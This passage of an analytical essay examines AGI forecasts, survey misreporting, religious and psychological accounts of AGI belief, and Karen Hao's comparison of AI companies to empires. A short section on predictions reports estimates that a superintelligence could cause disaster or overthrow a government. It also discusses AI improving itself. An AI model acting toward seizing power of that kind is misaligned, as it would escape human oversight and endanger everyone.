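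The 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, which includes robots. AAAI warned that the embodied AI group was self-selected and might be biased. Those who chose to answer the AGI questions could also be biased.

Hao, citing a 2025 survey that is almost certainly this one, told Scientific American that roughly 75% of "long-standing AI researchers who are not in the pocket of industry" don't think we are on the path to AGI. That description doesn't fit the sample well, since a fifth of the respondents were students and nearly a fifth worked in corporate research. More importantly, the question was about scaling up current approaches. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and, without contradiction, expect AGI within ten years from scaling combined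 with one new idea.

Journalists also changed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of the 475 doubted the scaling of large language models, although the question covered every current approach. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, described the question correctly, but the rest of the headline called the investment a dead end.

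Researchers' forecasts of when AGI will arrive moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by about 2060. In its 2023 survey, the date was 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, so the most likely explanation is that researchers revised their views after seeing what these systems could do.

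Later results have undercut some of the sceptics' forecasts. Live Science quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the AAAI panel, as saying that gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after the release of GPT-4. Progress has been expensive, but it's hard to call it incremental. In 2024 the best models could barely solve any problems in a high-school mathematics competition (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). A year later they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

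In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of respondents said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Neural networks have since produced most of the new mathematics that has come from AI, though symbolic programs help to check some of the proofs. Half looks too high, although nobody knows how to measure the symbolic share of such a system.

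Other sceptical claims are as hard to refute as Amodei's "could". In early 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that making large language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, according to Fortune. These models have improved since then, partly because companies made them bigger and partly because of newer methods, such as training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. LeCun and the AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling would be enough can therefore say that scaling alone didn't produce the improvement, or that no model has reached human level yet.

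### People who changed their forecasts

Patel has changed his view more than most. In 2025 he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. He recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he spent a year and a half as one of the main people arguing that models lacked basic learning abilities, which made them less productive. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now thinks it will be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

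The evidence Patel gave for his new forecast included several measurements:

- METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, with most of the speed-up probably due to AI.
- Anthropic said that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.
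- OpenAI said that the tenth of its researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 a day of coding agents to over $7,000 during the summer.

Both companies have an interest in impressing investors, so METR's finding deserves the most weight.

AI's results in mathematics influenced Patel even more. About two years earlier, he had asked Dario Amodei why models that knew so much about so many fields never connected ideas from them to make discoveries. He changed his mind when AI began to do this in mathematics. Because he had said what was missing before it appeared, his belief worked more like a forecast than a faith.

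Patel's new forecast may still be wrong, because it depends on AI research being like the mathematics that AI does best, where the problem is well defined and success is easy to check. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI labs don't need much theory. They want recipes that make training cheaper or models smarter, and a machine could find these by persistently trying combinations of known ideas. One reader who uses AI at work every day objected that he was seeing nothing of the sort. Patel partly agrees, saying it is "totally wrong" to look at a model like GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work.

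Erdil's timeline is longer than Patel's, but it has also shortened. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on a podcast episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. By November 2026 his median estimate for full automation was 2040. Full automation may be harder to achieve than AGI, so his timeline may have shortened by more than these dates suggest.

Erdil's main disagreement with people who expect superintelligence soon is about the software-only singularity. This is a version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion in which the supply of computers and data stays roughly fixed, and AI improves itself only by finding more efficient ways to use them. If this self-improvement ran long enough before fading, it might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil told Patel that the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in this, and gave it a 10–20% chance of happening within three years.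 Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%.

Some forecasts have also moved later, including those of the enthusiasts who were disappointed by GPT-5. In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in his scenario and gave his own estimate as "around 2030". A year later he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Someone responding to evidence would move an estimate later after a slow year and earlier after a fast one, but so would someone following the mood of their friends, and many of these forecasters talk to each other. Patel's case is more convincing because he cited events rather than other people's opinions.

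Some of these disagreements can be settled soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil predicts only robots that fold laundry and AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam.

### Beliefs that are harder to test

These forecasts are all about what AI will be able to do and when. Evidence can count against such beliefs, and has done so for both believers and sceptics. Evidence about what AGI would do to humanity is much harder to find, and talk about AGI sounds most religious on that subject.

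Demis Hassabis expects "an era of maximum human flourishing" in which people colonise the galaxy, MIT Technology Review reports. The prediction has no deadline, so a believer could explain a miserable decade after AGI as a difficult transition. OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity is also hard to test. Someone would have to choose a date and a measure, such as the income of the poorest tenth of the world's people, and estimate how those people would have fared without AGI.

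Predictions of catastrophe are no easier to check. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as possible. He also gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If none exists by November 2027, that will be only weak evidence against the second estimate, because he already thought this outcome more likely. The 50% estimate is harder to test. A disaster might leave no one alive to check it, a good outcome would also be consistent with it, and a slowdown would leave it untested because it assumes that companies press ahead.

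The behaviour of existing AI ought to provide some evidence in the meantime. Most current models seem fairly nice, but in their conversation with Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much this reveals about future systems that would far outnumber and outthink people.

A belief that is hard to test isn't necessarily faith. Christiano's estimate of 50% reflects a great deal of uncertainty, and a person can hold such a view while looking for anything that might change it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has put the chance that AGI would be a catastrophe at 99.5%. He has arguments for this but no record of similar cases to check them against, and it's hard to see how arguments alone could justify such confidence. A founder who is equally sure that AGI will benefit everyone has the same problem.

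## AGI as a response to uncertainty

Some critics think people build AGI because they can't bear uncertainty about the future. This charge of seeking certainty can mean three things. A person may want a machine that removes uncertainty from life by curing diseases, predicting events and settling hard questions. A person may be more certain that AGI will come than the evidence justifies. Or a company may present AGI as inevitable so that people stop objecting to it.

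Only the wish to remove uncertainty is a reason to build AGI; overconfidence is an error, and talk of inevitability is a tactic. The record of past forecasts can reveal overconfidence, whatever its cause. Talk of inevitability could serve a wish for profit or power just as well. The three don't have to occur together. An engineer who enjoys uncertainty may still be overconfident, and a salesman may call AGI inevitable while privately doubting that it will work.

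### Idols and the unknown

A. G. Elrod, who teaches English and AI ethics in the Netherlands, argues in Christianity Today's *The Silicon Calf* (2025) that AGI answers an old religious need:

1. People find it hard to live with the unknown, even when they believe that God is looking after them.
2. When they can't see or control their god, they make one that they can. The Israelites made the golden calf when Moses had been away on Mount Sinai for too long.
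3. Enthusiasts expect AGI to guide humanity through problems that nobody can solve now, including death.
4. The hope of AGI is therefore a new golden calf, "a god with power over uncertainty, and a god humans can control".

Elrod supports the third premise with quotations from executives. Masayoshi Son, who runs the investment company SoftBank, said that superintelligence would evolve into "Super Wisdom" and contribute to everyone's happiness. Demis Hassabis said in October 2024 that AGI would come within ten years and cure all diseases. Three months later, he shortened the timeline to five years.

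Most of these promises are about health and prosperity rather than certainty. Cancer researchers also hope to end a disease, and we can explain that hope without a theory of idols. Son's remark fits Elrod's argument best, because people who don't know what to do lack wisdom. Elrod offers the diagnosis only as a suspicion, and would accept a cancer treatment that AGI had helped to find.

The American philosopher John Dewey gave a secular account of a similar impulse in *The Quest for Certainty* (1929). He wrote that people in a dangerous world look for security in two ways. They try to win over the powers that decide their fate, through prayer, sacrifice and ritual, or they invent practical arts, such as building and weaving, that put nature to use. Practical work never gives complete certainty, because circumstances change and plans fail. Dewey thought this was why philosophers since the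 Greeks had ranked pure knowledge of unchanging things above practical work. He wanted them to give up the search for certainty and work as experimental scientists do, by acting on a hypothesis and correcting it in light of the result.

Dewey's distinction between practical art and the quest for certainty counts against Elrod's argument. Building a machine to cure diseases is a practical art, even if the builders exaggerate what the machine will do. It becomes a quest for certainty only when someone expects final answers that nobody will need to check. Apart from Son's remark, Elrod's quotations don't show anyone expecting that.

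The Catholic Church has made the charge of idolatry too. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note approved by Pope Francis, mentions the optimism about AGI among some scientists and futurists. It then warns that some people turn to AI for meaning that only God can give, and that putting a human artefact in God's place is idolatry. According to the note, AI may be more seductive than older idols because it at least seems to speak, whereas the idols in the Psalms had mouths but could not. The note adds that people would really be worshipping humanity, since humans make AI and train it on their own work.

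The Vatican describes a need for meaning rather than certainty. Its warning applies as much to people who confide in a chatbot as to those who build one, so it explains little about why companies race.

Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. In a passage that Cal Newport quotes in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, Leo asks everyone "to abandon the construction of yet another Tower of Babel". The builders in Genesis fear being scattered across the earth, but they also want to make a name for themselves. Readers usually take the story as a warning about pride, and Newport likewise accuses AI leaders of hubris, which is closer to ambition than to fear of the unknown.

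Newport also retells a story from the philosopher Meghan Sullivan about a technology executive who went to Mass during a meeting on AI ethics at the Vatican. He wasn't Catholic, but he told Sullivan that he wanted to keep in touch with what humans have always cared about. Newport found this chilling and compares AI companies to the priests and prophets of a digital god. But the executive apparently didn't expect his own AI to supply values, since he went to church to find them.

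The philosopher William Dembski, best known for defending intelligent design, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction* that AGI is an idol whose power comes from people's faith that it is attainable, whether or not it is. He asks whether AGI would still be an idol if it arrived and clearly exceeded every human ability, but sets the question aside because he sees no good evidence that it will. The question is harder to set aside now that AI agents do days of skilled work. A believer could answer that a working machine can be an idol too, but the charge of idolatry would then be about how people treat the machine and would no longer explain why they built it.

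### Loss of control in the laboratory

Elrod's opening premises are partly psychological, and psychologists have tested similar claims. According to compensatory control theory, people who feel they lack control over their lives compensate by seeing more order in the world or by trusting more in an outside power such as God or the government. If that is right, people who feel helpless about illness or politics might find the idea of a superintelligence attractive.

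*Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reports six experiments on seeing patterns that aren't there. The table gives one main result from each. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the loss of control had no effect, and psychologists usually want it below 0.05.

| How participants lost control | Measure | Less control | Comparison | P value |
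|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random feedback on a puzzle | Score for needing structure | 44.9 | 38.2 | 0.045 |
| Random feedback on a puzzle | Images seen in 12 pictures that had none | 5.16 | 3.47 | 0.09 |
| Recalled a situation they couldn't control | Belief that a superstitious act affected an outcome | 4.92 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| Recalled a threat they couldn't control | Images seen in 10 pictures of random dots | 2.92 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
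| Read that the stock market was volatile | Share who invested in the less-covered of two companies | 25% | 58% | 0.03 |
| Recalled a situation they couldn't control | Images seen in pictures that had none | 5.44 | 3.47 | 0.03 |

In the stock market experiment, participants read 16 good and 8 bad statements about one company, and 8 good and 4 bad about the other. The proportions were the same, so neither company looked better. But people who had read about a volatile market remembered an average of five bad statements about the second company instead of the actual four, and tended to avoid it. In the last experiment, some people thought about their most important value after recalling the situation. They saw an average of only 3.24 images, about as few as people who had recalled nothing.

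All the P values in the table are near the threshold, and one is above it. If the effect were real and the studies were large enough to detect it reliably, some of the values should have been much smaller. The samples ranged from about 25 to 50 people. Whitson and Galinsky conceded that the samples were small but thought the consistent results made up for it.

In the same year, Aaron Kay and colleagues tested whether feeling a lack of control affects belief in God. They asked people to recall a pleasant event over which they had either total control or none, and then to rate how likely it was that God controls what happens in the world. Those who recalled having no control believed more strongly in a God who controls events, but no more strongly in a God who only created the universe. Other researchers had cited the paper about 600 times by 2018, but this result came from an experiment with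 nine people per group.

*Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019), which Kay co-authored, repeated the main comparison with 829 adults. On a seven-point scale, Americans who recalled having no control averaged 3.37 and those who recalled having control averaged 3.20. In the Netherlands the difference was reversed, with averages of 2.55 for no control and 2.76 for control. The American results were about 11 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one, and the Dutch results about 5 times as probable.

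One link did hold up among the Americans, who believed more strongly in a controlling God if they generally felt less in control of their lives. The Dutch participants showed no such pattern. The American result doesn't show which came first, since people who think God controls events may feel less in control for that reason.

The results on pattern-seeing have also held up poorly. *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reports seven experiments that found no effect of lost control on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs or the tendency to detect other beings. A pooled analysis of 55 earlier studies had found a correlation of 0.24 between losing control and various ways of seeking order. According to Hoogeveen and colleagues, van Elk and Lodder reduced it to 0.19 after correcting for a probable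 coding error and for missing studies. If the effect exists, it is probably small.

*Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition* (Greenaway, Louis and Hornsey, 2013) reports that people who lost control believed more in the ability to foresee the future, and that this belief made people feel more in control. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2027 might get the same comfort. But the finding depends on the same kind of experiment as the others, so it should be repeated with a larger sample before anyone relies on it.

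Many experiments of this kind used students, and their results may not apply to company founders. The main problem may be the task rather than the students' age or education, since the analysis of 55 studies found no significant difference between college students and other participants. Recalling an event for a few minutes and then rating a statement is very different from spending years building a company. Founders also chose an unusually uncertain career, which suggests that they tolerate uncertainty better than most people.

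According to the theory, people turn to outside powers when they can't act for themselves, but the heads of AI companies can act more effectively than almost anyone. They may still feel helpless about ageing and death. But if the theory applies to AGI at all, it probably fits the people who use AI or read about it better than the people who build it.

### Presenting AGI as inevitable

Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that companies and investors benefit from uncertainty about AGI, which is almost the opposite of Elrod's argument. Ordinary hype is about a product that soon either works or disappoints, but what the paper calls "deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which nobody can check now.

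Belsunces lists nine uncertainties. Four are about what AGI is, what it will do, when it will come and what it will be worth. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics.

These uncertainties attract investment and influence policy in several steps. Because the definition of AGI is vague, very different investors can each imagine the product they want. Detailed scenarios and confident metaphors, which Belsunces calls sociotechnical fictions, make a machine that doesn't exist seem almost real. A predicted date that is near but flexible makes investors hurry and protects the promoters if they miss it. Governments hear that AGI could decide which country dominates, so holding back looks reckless. The money then pays for projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure that President Trump endorsed, and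 the construction makes AGI look more inevitable.

People can also profit from the dangers of AI. Altman co-founded Worldcoin, which offers people a way to prove their identity in a world full of AI. Belsunces points out that Altman is therefore selling both a problem and its solution.

This theory explains well how AGI could attract money before it worked. It explains less of the investment in 2026, because Belsunces assumes AGI is "almost entirely speculative", while investors can now see large revenues and capable agents. The argument about dates is also too flexible. Belsunces says that predicting AGI soon creates urgency and predicting it much later lets companies avoid accountability, so any forecast a company made would support the theory.

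In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan calls the process "the manufacture of inevitability". He says that executives talk about AGI as if it were a natural force rather than something they have chosen to build. Treating "alignment" as the central problem adds to this impression, because it assumes that someone will build superhuman AI and leaves only the question of how to control it. As researchers and money move towards AGI, less of each goes to other kinds of AI, which helps make the prediction come true. Meanwhile, people stop asking whether anyone should build AGI.

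O'Sullivan says that forecasters have predicted for decades that AGI is five to twenty years away, which is soon enough to justify investment but too distant to hold them accountable. But many forecasts have moved earlier since ChatGPT came out, so the predicted date doesn't always recede. He also doesn't think the companies are seeking certainty. He writes that superintelligence "is really" about profit, and that companies drop the rhetoric when it conflicts with capital and control. If he's right, they would stop calling AGI inevitable as soon as that claim was no longer profitable.

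In *On Inevitability* (2026), Fernando Borretti argues that superintelligence isn't inevitable, though he admits that it's easy to think so when AI has improved so much in five years. Part of the confusion is about who could stop it. If OpenAI gave up, Google and DeepSeek would probably carry on, so OpenAI can truthfully say that its own restraint would achieve little, but that doesn't show that governments couldn't stop all of them together. Altman told Musk in a private email in 2015 that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so the belief in inevitability isn't always a public relations tactic.

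### Builders who fear AGI

Building AGI is an odd way to seek certainty when many of its builders are unsure when it will come and afraid of what it will do. In 2011 Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to Belsunces. Dario Amodei forecast 2026 but also allowed for a much later date. The Israelites didn't expect the golden calf to kill them, whereas Altman and Musk have both warned that AGI could be catastrophic.

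Critics can reply that the builders are certain that AGI will arrive and unsure only of the result, much as a Christian can be sure of the Last Judgement but not of salvation. That description fits executives who say that AGI is coming whether we like it or not. It may not fit Legg, because his forecast doesn't show how likely he thought it was that AGI would never come.

The reply also changes the meaning of certainty-seeking. It criticizes the builders for being too sure that AGI will arrive, but Elrod's argument works only if that certainty relieves them, and there is little relief in being sure of the arrival of something that might kill everyone.

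A defender of Elrod could say that a frightening belief can still satisfy a wish for order. In their experiment about threats, Whitson and Galinsky found that people who lacked control also saw more conspiracies (4.42 against 3.50). A conspiracy is unpleasant to believe in, but it explains events. Expecting AGI might likewise turn many vague worries about the future into a single danger people can work on. This is the most plausible version of the certainty explanation, but van Elk and Lodder found no effect of lost control on conspiracy beliefs.

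Some people keep building AGI even though they see a serious chance of catastrophe, which is close to believing that AGI will make the future less predictable. If a wish for certainty drove them, that belief should make them lose interest.

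## The comparison between AI companies and empires

Founders who want control have a better reason to keep building a machine they fear than founders who want certainty, because a dangerous machine is also a powerful one. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), which draws on about 300 interviews, makes the best-known case that the desire for control explains the race. In a passage reproduced in the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao*, Hao writes that she has found "only one metaphor" for the leading AI companies: empires.

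### Four parallels

Hao restated the comparison in an interview with The Intercept (2026). She said empires take resources that aren't theirs, exploit labour, control what people know, and claim they must expand to beat an evil rival.

The resources include the books, pictures and personal data that companies use to train models without asking or paying. Companies reply that the material was public and that training on it is fair use under copyright law. Hao told the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, about two people who run a Māori radio station in New Zealand. They say that colonisers took their people's land and tried to sell it back, and that companies now do the same with their data.

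AI companies also need land, power and water. Sam Altman wants 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033, at an estimated cost of $10 trillion. That would be about 45 times the 5.5 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Hao's main example for water is a $200 million data centre that Google proposed for Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in Santiago, Chile. In 2019, during a long drought, Google applied to draw up to 169 litres of drinking water a second. Over a year, that would be slightly more than all the residents used.

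The best-documented labour case comes from Kenya. Before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama to label violent and sexual text so that a filter could learn to block it. The text came from the internet and from OpenAI's own models. *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that one worker, Mophat Okinyi, had a quota of 15,000 items a month. Okinyi became anxious and withdrawn, and his wife left him and took his stepdaughter.

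TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* revealed that the workers earned less than $2 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home, for work worth $200,000 overall, according to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*. Hao contrasts this with the pay of AI researchers, which can exceed $1 million, about five times the value of all the work. OpenAI could easily have afforded to pay more, though Sama paid the workers.

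Such pay is also part of Hao's argument about knowledge. In Masters of Scale's *How today's AI giants mirror global empires of the past*, she says that it has drawn top researchers from universities to companies, which suppress inconvenient results. She says it is as if oil companies employed most of the world's climate scientists. The most famous case is that of Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after managers objected to a paper she co-wrote on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google said she had resigned.

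However, the companies' control over knowledge is far from complete. Most respondents to the 2025 survey that Hao cites against AGI were academics, who were free to express their doubts. Outsiders' knowledge of the companies' models and plans is easier for the companies to control. After Hao published a critical profile of OpenAI in 2020, the company refused to talk to her for three years.

Hao says OpenAI has changed which rival it casts as evil to suit its needs, first Google and now China. In *Why AI Companies Are 'Modern-Day Empires'* (Kuo, 2025), she cites a 2024 newspaper essay by Altman in which he presented the future as a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. OpenAI has since offered to build "democratic AI rails" around the world. Hao finds the phrase hollow because the public has no say in how OpenAI develops its models or what data it uses.

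A rival can be a real threat even if a company exaggerates it for its own benefit. Hao herself told Democracy Now! that the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched American models with about a hundredth of the computing resources, which would have given American labs good reason to fear it.

### Belief as a civilising mission

European empires said they were bringing progress and salvation to the people they conquered. Hao thinks OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity serves the same purpose. She told Kuo that a civilising mission was a fifth feature of empires, though she didn't always list it separately. She also told Scientific American that colonialism was "the fusion of capitalism and ideology".

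Hao says the promise of AGI helps companies justify expansion in three ways. It makes present harm seem acceptable for the sake of a much larger future good. It makes critics seem to be blocking a cure for cancer. It also gives each company a reason to keep AGI for itself, since the wrong owner could cause disaster. According to Hao, believers who expect utopia and believers who expect extinction both conclude that their own side must control the technology.

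For example, Hao says that when she wrote about the Kenyan workers for *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI commented that the work was necessary for its mission of benefiting humanity. She wondered whom the company counted as having humanity.

People can use a mission to justify harm whether or not they believe in it. Many missionaries believed what they preached, and their belief probably made them more useful to the empires that protected them. Hao's reports of fervent believers at OpenAI are therefore consistent with her comparison. But if those believers are sincere, the mission is also one of their motives, not just a cover for others.

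Some evidence suggests that leaders doubt parts of their own message. Hao says some of them admit that the way they are developing AI will "inflame inequality", according to Michigan Public's *AI development is driving economic inequality, says tech critic Karen Hao* (2026). She doesn't name them or say how many there are. The admission could also mean that they expect inequality to rise first and everyone to benefit later.

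### The error about water

The first edition of *Empire of AI* said that the Cerrillos data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population. Hao repeated the claim to Hendrix in May 2025. Masley (2025) pointed out in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that this implied each resident used about 0.2 litres a day, when adults need to drink at least two. WIRED (2025) reported that Masley runs an effective-altruist organisation in Washington. Critics of AGI blame effective altruism, among other movements, for the race, but his affiliation does not affect the arithmetic.

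Hao and a Chilean collaborator traced the error to a government document that labelled cubic metres as litres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the document understated the town's water use by a factor of 1,000. In a correction published that December, Hao (2025) redid the sum with the right units:

5,329,584,000 litres a year ÷ 5,097,946,720 litres a year = 1.045

The first number is the most water that Google could have drawn, and the second is what the residents used in 2019. The book now says the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

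Masley also objected to using the maximum. A Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used only about a fifth of its allowance, and Masley estimated that the Chilean site would have added about 3% to demand on a water system serving 650,000 people. Hao kept the maximum because researchers don't agree on how much to subtract, and because companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it requested a 48% increase in its allowance at three data centres in Spain. Semafor reported that Google, after a court fight, gave its own figure for Cerrillos of 7.6 million litres a day, which is about half the maximum and a little over half of what the residents used.

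Hao also changed "consume" to "use" in the book's estimate that AI could consume 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The figure in the study she cited was for withdrawals, which include water that power plants take from a river and put back. The study estimated consumption, meaning water that evaporates, at about a tenth of that. Masley commended Hao for the corrections and said the chapter now gave readers a better understanding, though some disagreements remained.

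Correcting the water figure does not affect Hao's evidence about labour, research or rivals. Even at Google's lower figure, the data centre would have been a heavy burden on a town in a drought. But the original figure made the project look like plunder that no town could rationally accept. With the correction, it could be the kind of trade Masley describes, in which a place gives up some water for taxable industry.

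The outcome also fits the comparison with empires poorly, because residents changed the plans of one of the richest companies in the world, although they had to fight for years. Google received its first permit in 2020 and met fierce local resistance. A Chilean court later partly reversed the permit, and in September 2024 Google said it would start again "from scratch" with a different cooling system, according to CBS News.

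### Conduct, intent and pretext

People who compare AI companies with empires can mean any of three claims:

- Conduct: the companies act like empires.
- Intent: their leaders want to build empires.
- Pretext: their leaders talk about AGI to gain money or power, and don't really care about building it.

Hao's argument is mostly about how the companies behave. According to The Creative Process, she has said that they "operate exactly like empires of old". "Exactly" is too strong. Her book calls the comparison a "metaphor", which is easier to defend. In a review, the Center for Digital Action interprets "AI empire" as both a moral judgement and a description. Evidence about wages and water is directly relevant to that judgement, whatever anyone at the companies wanted.

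Hao sometimes goes further. Picciano notes in *Karen Hao* that a *New York Times* essay of hers was originally titled "Silicon Valley has imperial ambitions", although newspaper editors usually write the headlines. Drilled presents her as arguing that Altman and others are pursuing "not just corporate power but imperial power". Her best evidence of intent is that Altman, she says, learned from his mentors to aim for monopoly by tying together the people he knows and the companies he invests in, and does this deliberately. But many start-up founders get similar advice, and wanting a monopoly is very different from wanting an empire, unless the monopoly is over something that governments and other businesses can't do without.

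The main evidence for the pretext claim is that OpenAI's descriptions of AGI change with the audience. Hao says that Altman describes it to consumers as an amazing digital assistant and to Congress as a cure for cancer and poverty. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Someone might talk this way whether they believed all of these descriptions or none of them. For example, a politician who sincerely wants a new railway will tell commuters about journey times and builders about jobs.

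Hao also argues that data centres on this scale aren't technically necessary, and cites DeepSeek as proof. If she is right, OpenAI's stated reason for building them is a bad one, but it could still be OpenAI's real reason, since people often overestimate what they need.

The pretext claim also conflicts with the claim that faith drives the race, because nobody can be both a devout believer in AGI and indifferent to it. Critics who make both claims need to say which people each one describes, since AGI could be a goal for the researchers and a pretext for some of the executives who employ them. Hao leaves open whether Altman is a believer.

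### AGI as a way to end debate

The AI Now Institute is less interested in what executives believe than in what talk of AGI does to politics. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Companies say that AGI is close and will solve problems that people have failed to solve.
2. If that is true, almost any present cost is worth paying to get it sooner.
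3. Companies also say that if one of them doesn't build AGI, another will, so refusing to pay the cost would achieve nothing.
4. Officials who accept this have an excuse not to regulate the AI that already exists.

The AI Now Institute gives the example of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Schmidt dismissed concern about data centre emissions by saying that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway, so AGI has the best chance of doing it. AI Now replies that climate policy lacks political will and cooperation between countries, and that AGI wouldn't supply either. It adds that earlier promoters of technical fixes at least had to show how their product would solve the problem.

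The reply to Schmidt is convincing, but AI Now's wider claim that there is little behind the promises has become much less plausible since 2025. AI has now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so it is reasonable to expect it to help with some scientific problems. That makes the second step of the argument more tempting but no more valid, because even with a real chance of better batteries, a government would still have to decide how much pollution a particular town should put up with.

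Hao describes a similar effect in Washington. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to promote research and influence policy on the risks of advanced AI. She says the group's warnings about future models drew attention away from current models' effects on copyright, jobs and the environment.

AI Now describes who benefits from talk about AGI, but that doesn't explain why people talk about it. To show that companies promote AGI to avoid regulation, AI Now would need evidence such as internal messages that discuss the tactic, or companies that drop the subject when they face no threat of regulation.

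The tactic, if it is one, has also only partly worked, since people are evidently still arguing. Hao says that protests against data centres have broken out across the United States.

AI Now's own historical example suggests that governments don't need the idea of AGI to spend heavily on AI. In the 1980s, before the term "AGI" existed, the Reagan administration put $1 billion into the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate the field. AI Now calls the programme a failure.

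### Control of markets and control of AGI

A company can control AI in two senses. The first is control of markets and infrastructure, such as chips, data centres, training data and the apps through which people reach a model. Some companies already have this power, and competition authorities know how to measure it. The second is control of AGI itself, which would mean deciding what a machine capable of most intellectual work does, and for whom. This power would be much greater, but it would depend on the machine obeying its owner.

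A company can control computing power without controlling AGI, or the reverse. A company that rents data centres to every lab would earn money whoever built AGI, but would not command it. A lab might build AGI first and still depend on another company's computers. AI Now connects the two kinds of control by pointing out that scaling favoured the few companies that already had the data and computing power, and that AGI would concentrate more power in those companies.

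Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) objects to the first kind of control without mentioning the second. It warns that colonialism now "appropriates data", and its main example is health data from poorer regions. Whoever holds such data can train predictive models and decide who gets medicines and investment, all without AGI. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* similarly argues that the companies' power is a problem whether or not their technology works well.

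These two aims should lead to different behaviour. A company that wants to control a market should sell to as many customers as it can and make it hard for them to leave, whereas one that wants to control AGI should be willing to lose sales to keep its most capable model out of other people's hands. Most of Hao's evidence, including what she reports about data, wages and water, is about markets and infrastructure. She also reports that both factions at OpenAI want to be in charge of AGI themselves, which is evidence that they want to control the technology. The fight over who would run OpenAI is stronger evidence of this, because the people in it had to choose.

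### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious objection is that empires conquered territory and killed people who resisted, while AI companies buy land and hire lawyers to deal with opposition. Hao responds by pointing to the British East India Company, which began as a trader, turned its economic leverage in India into political power, and ended up ruling much of the subcontinent with the support of the British state. She thinks AI companies and the American government are now using each other in the same way.

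The East India Company shows that a company can become an empire. But it had a large army and collected taxes by force, and no AI company does either. If AI companies acquire comparable power, they will probably do it by making governments dependent on them. OpenAI's offer to build AI infrastructure for other countries could be a step in that direction, but those countries can still refuse.

Users can also refuse to use AI products. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users within weeks of its launch, according to IE University's *How AI Companies Became Empires*, and nobody forced them to sign up. This is a strong objection to the comparison if the users are supposed to be the colonised, but Hao is mainly concerned with other people. Artists didn't agree to let companies train models on their work, and the residents of Cerrillos didn't agree to supply Google with water.

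The data workers are a harder case because they accepted the jobs, but often for lack of alternatives. National Catholic Register's *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?*, citing *60 Minutes*, says many are well educated but earn only $1.50 to $2 an hour. The divide between rich and poor countries in who does this work is also becoming less clear. Hao says data annotation is now one of the fastest-growing job categories in the United States, where lawyers, doctors and scientists do it, some of them after losing jobs to AI.

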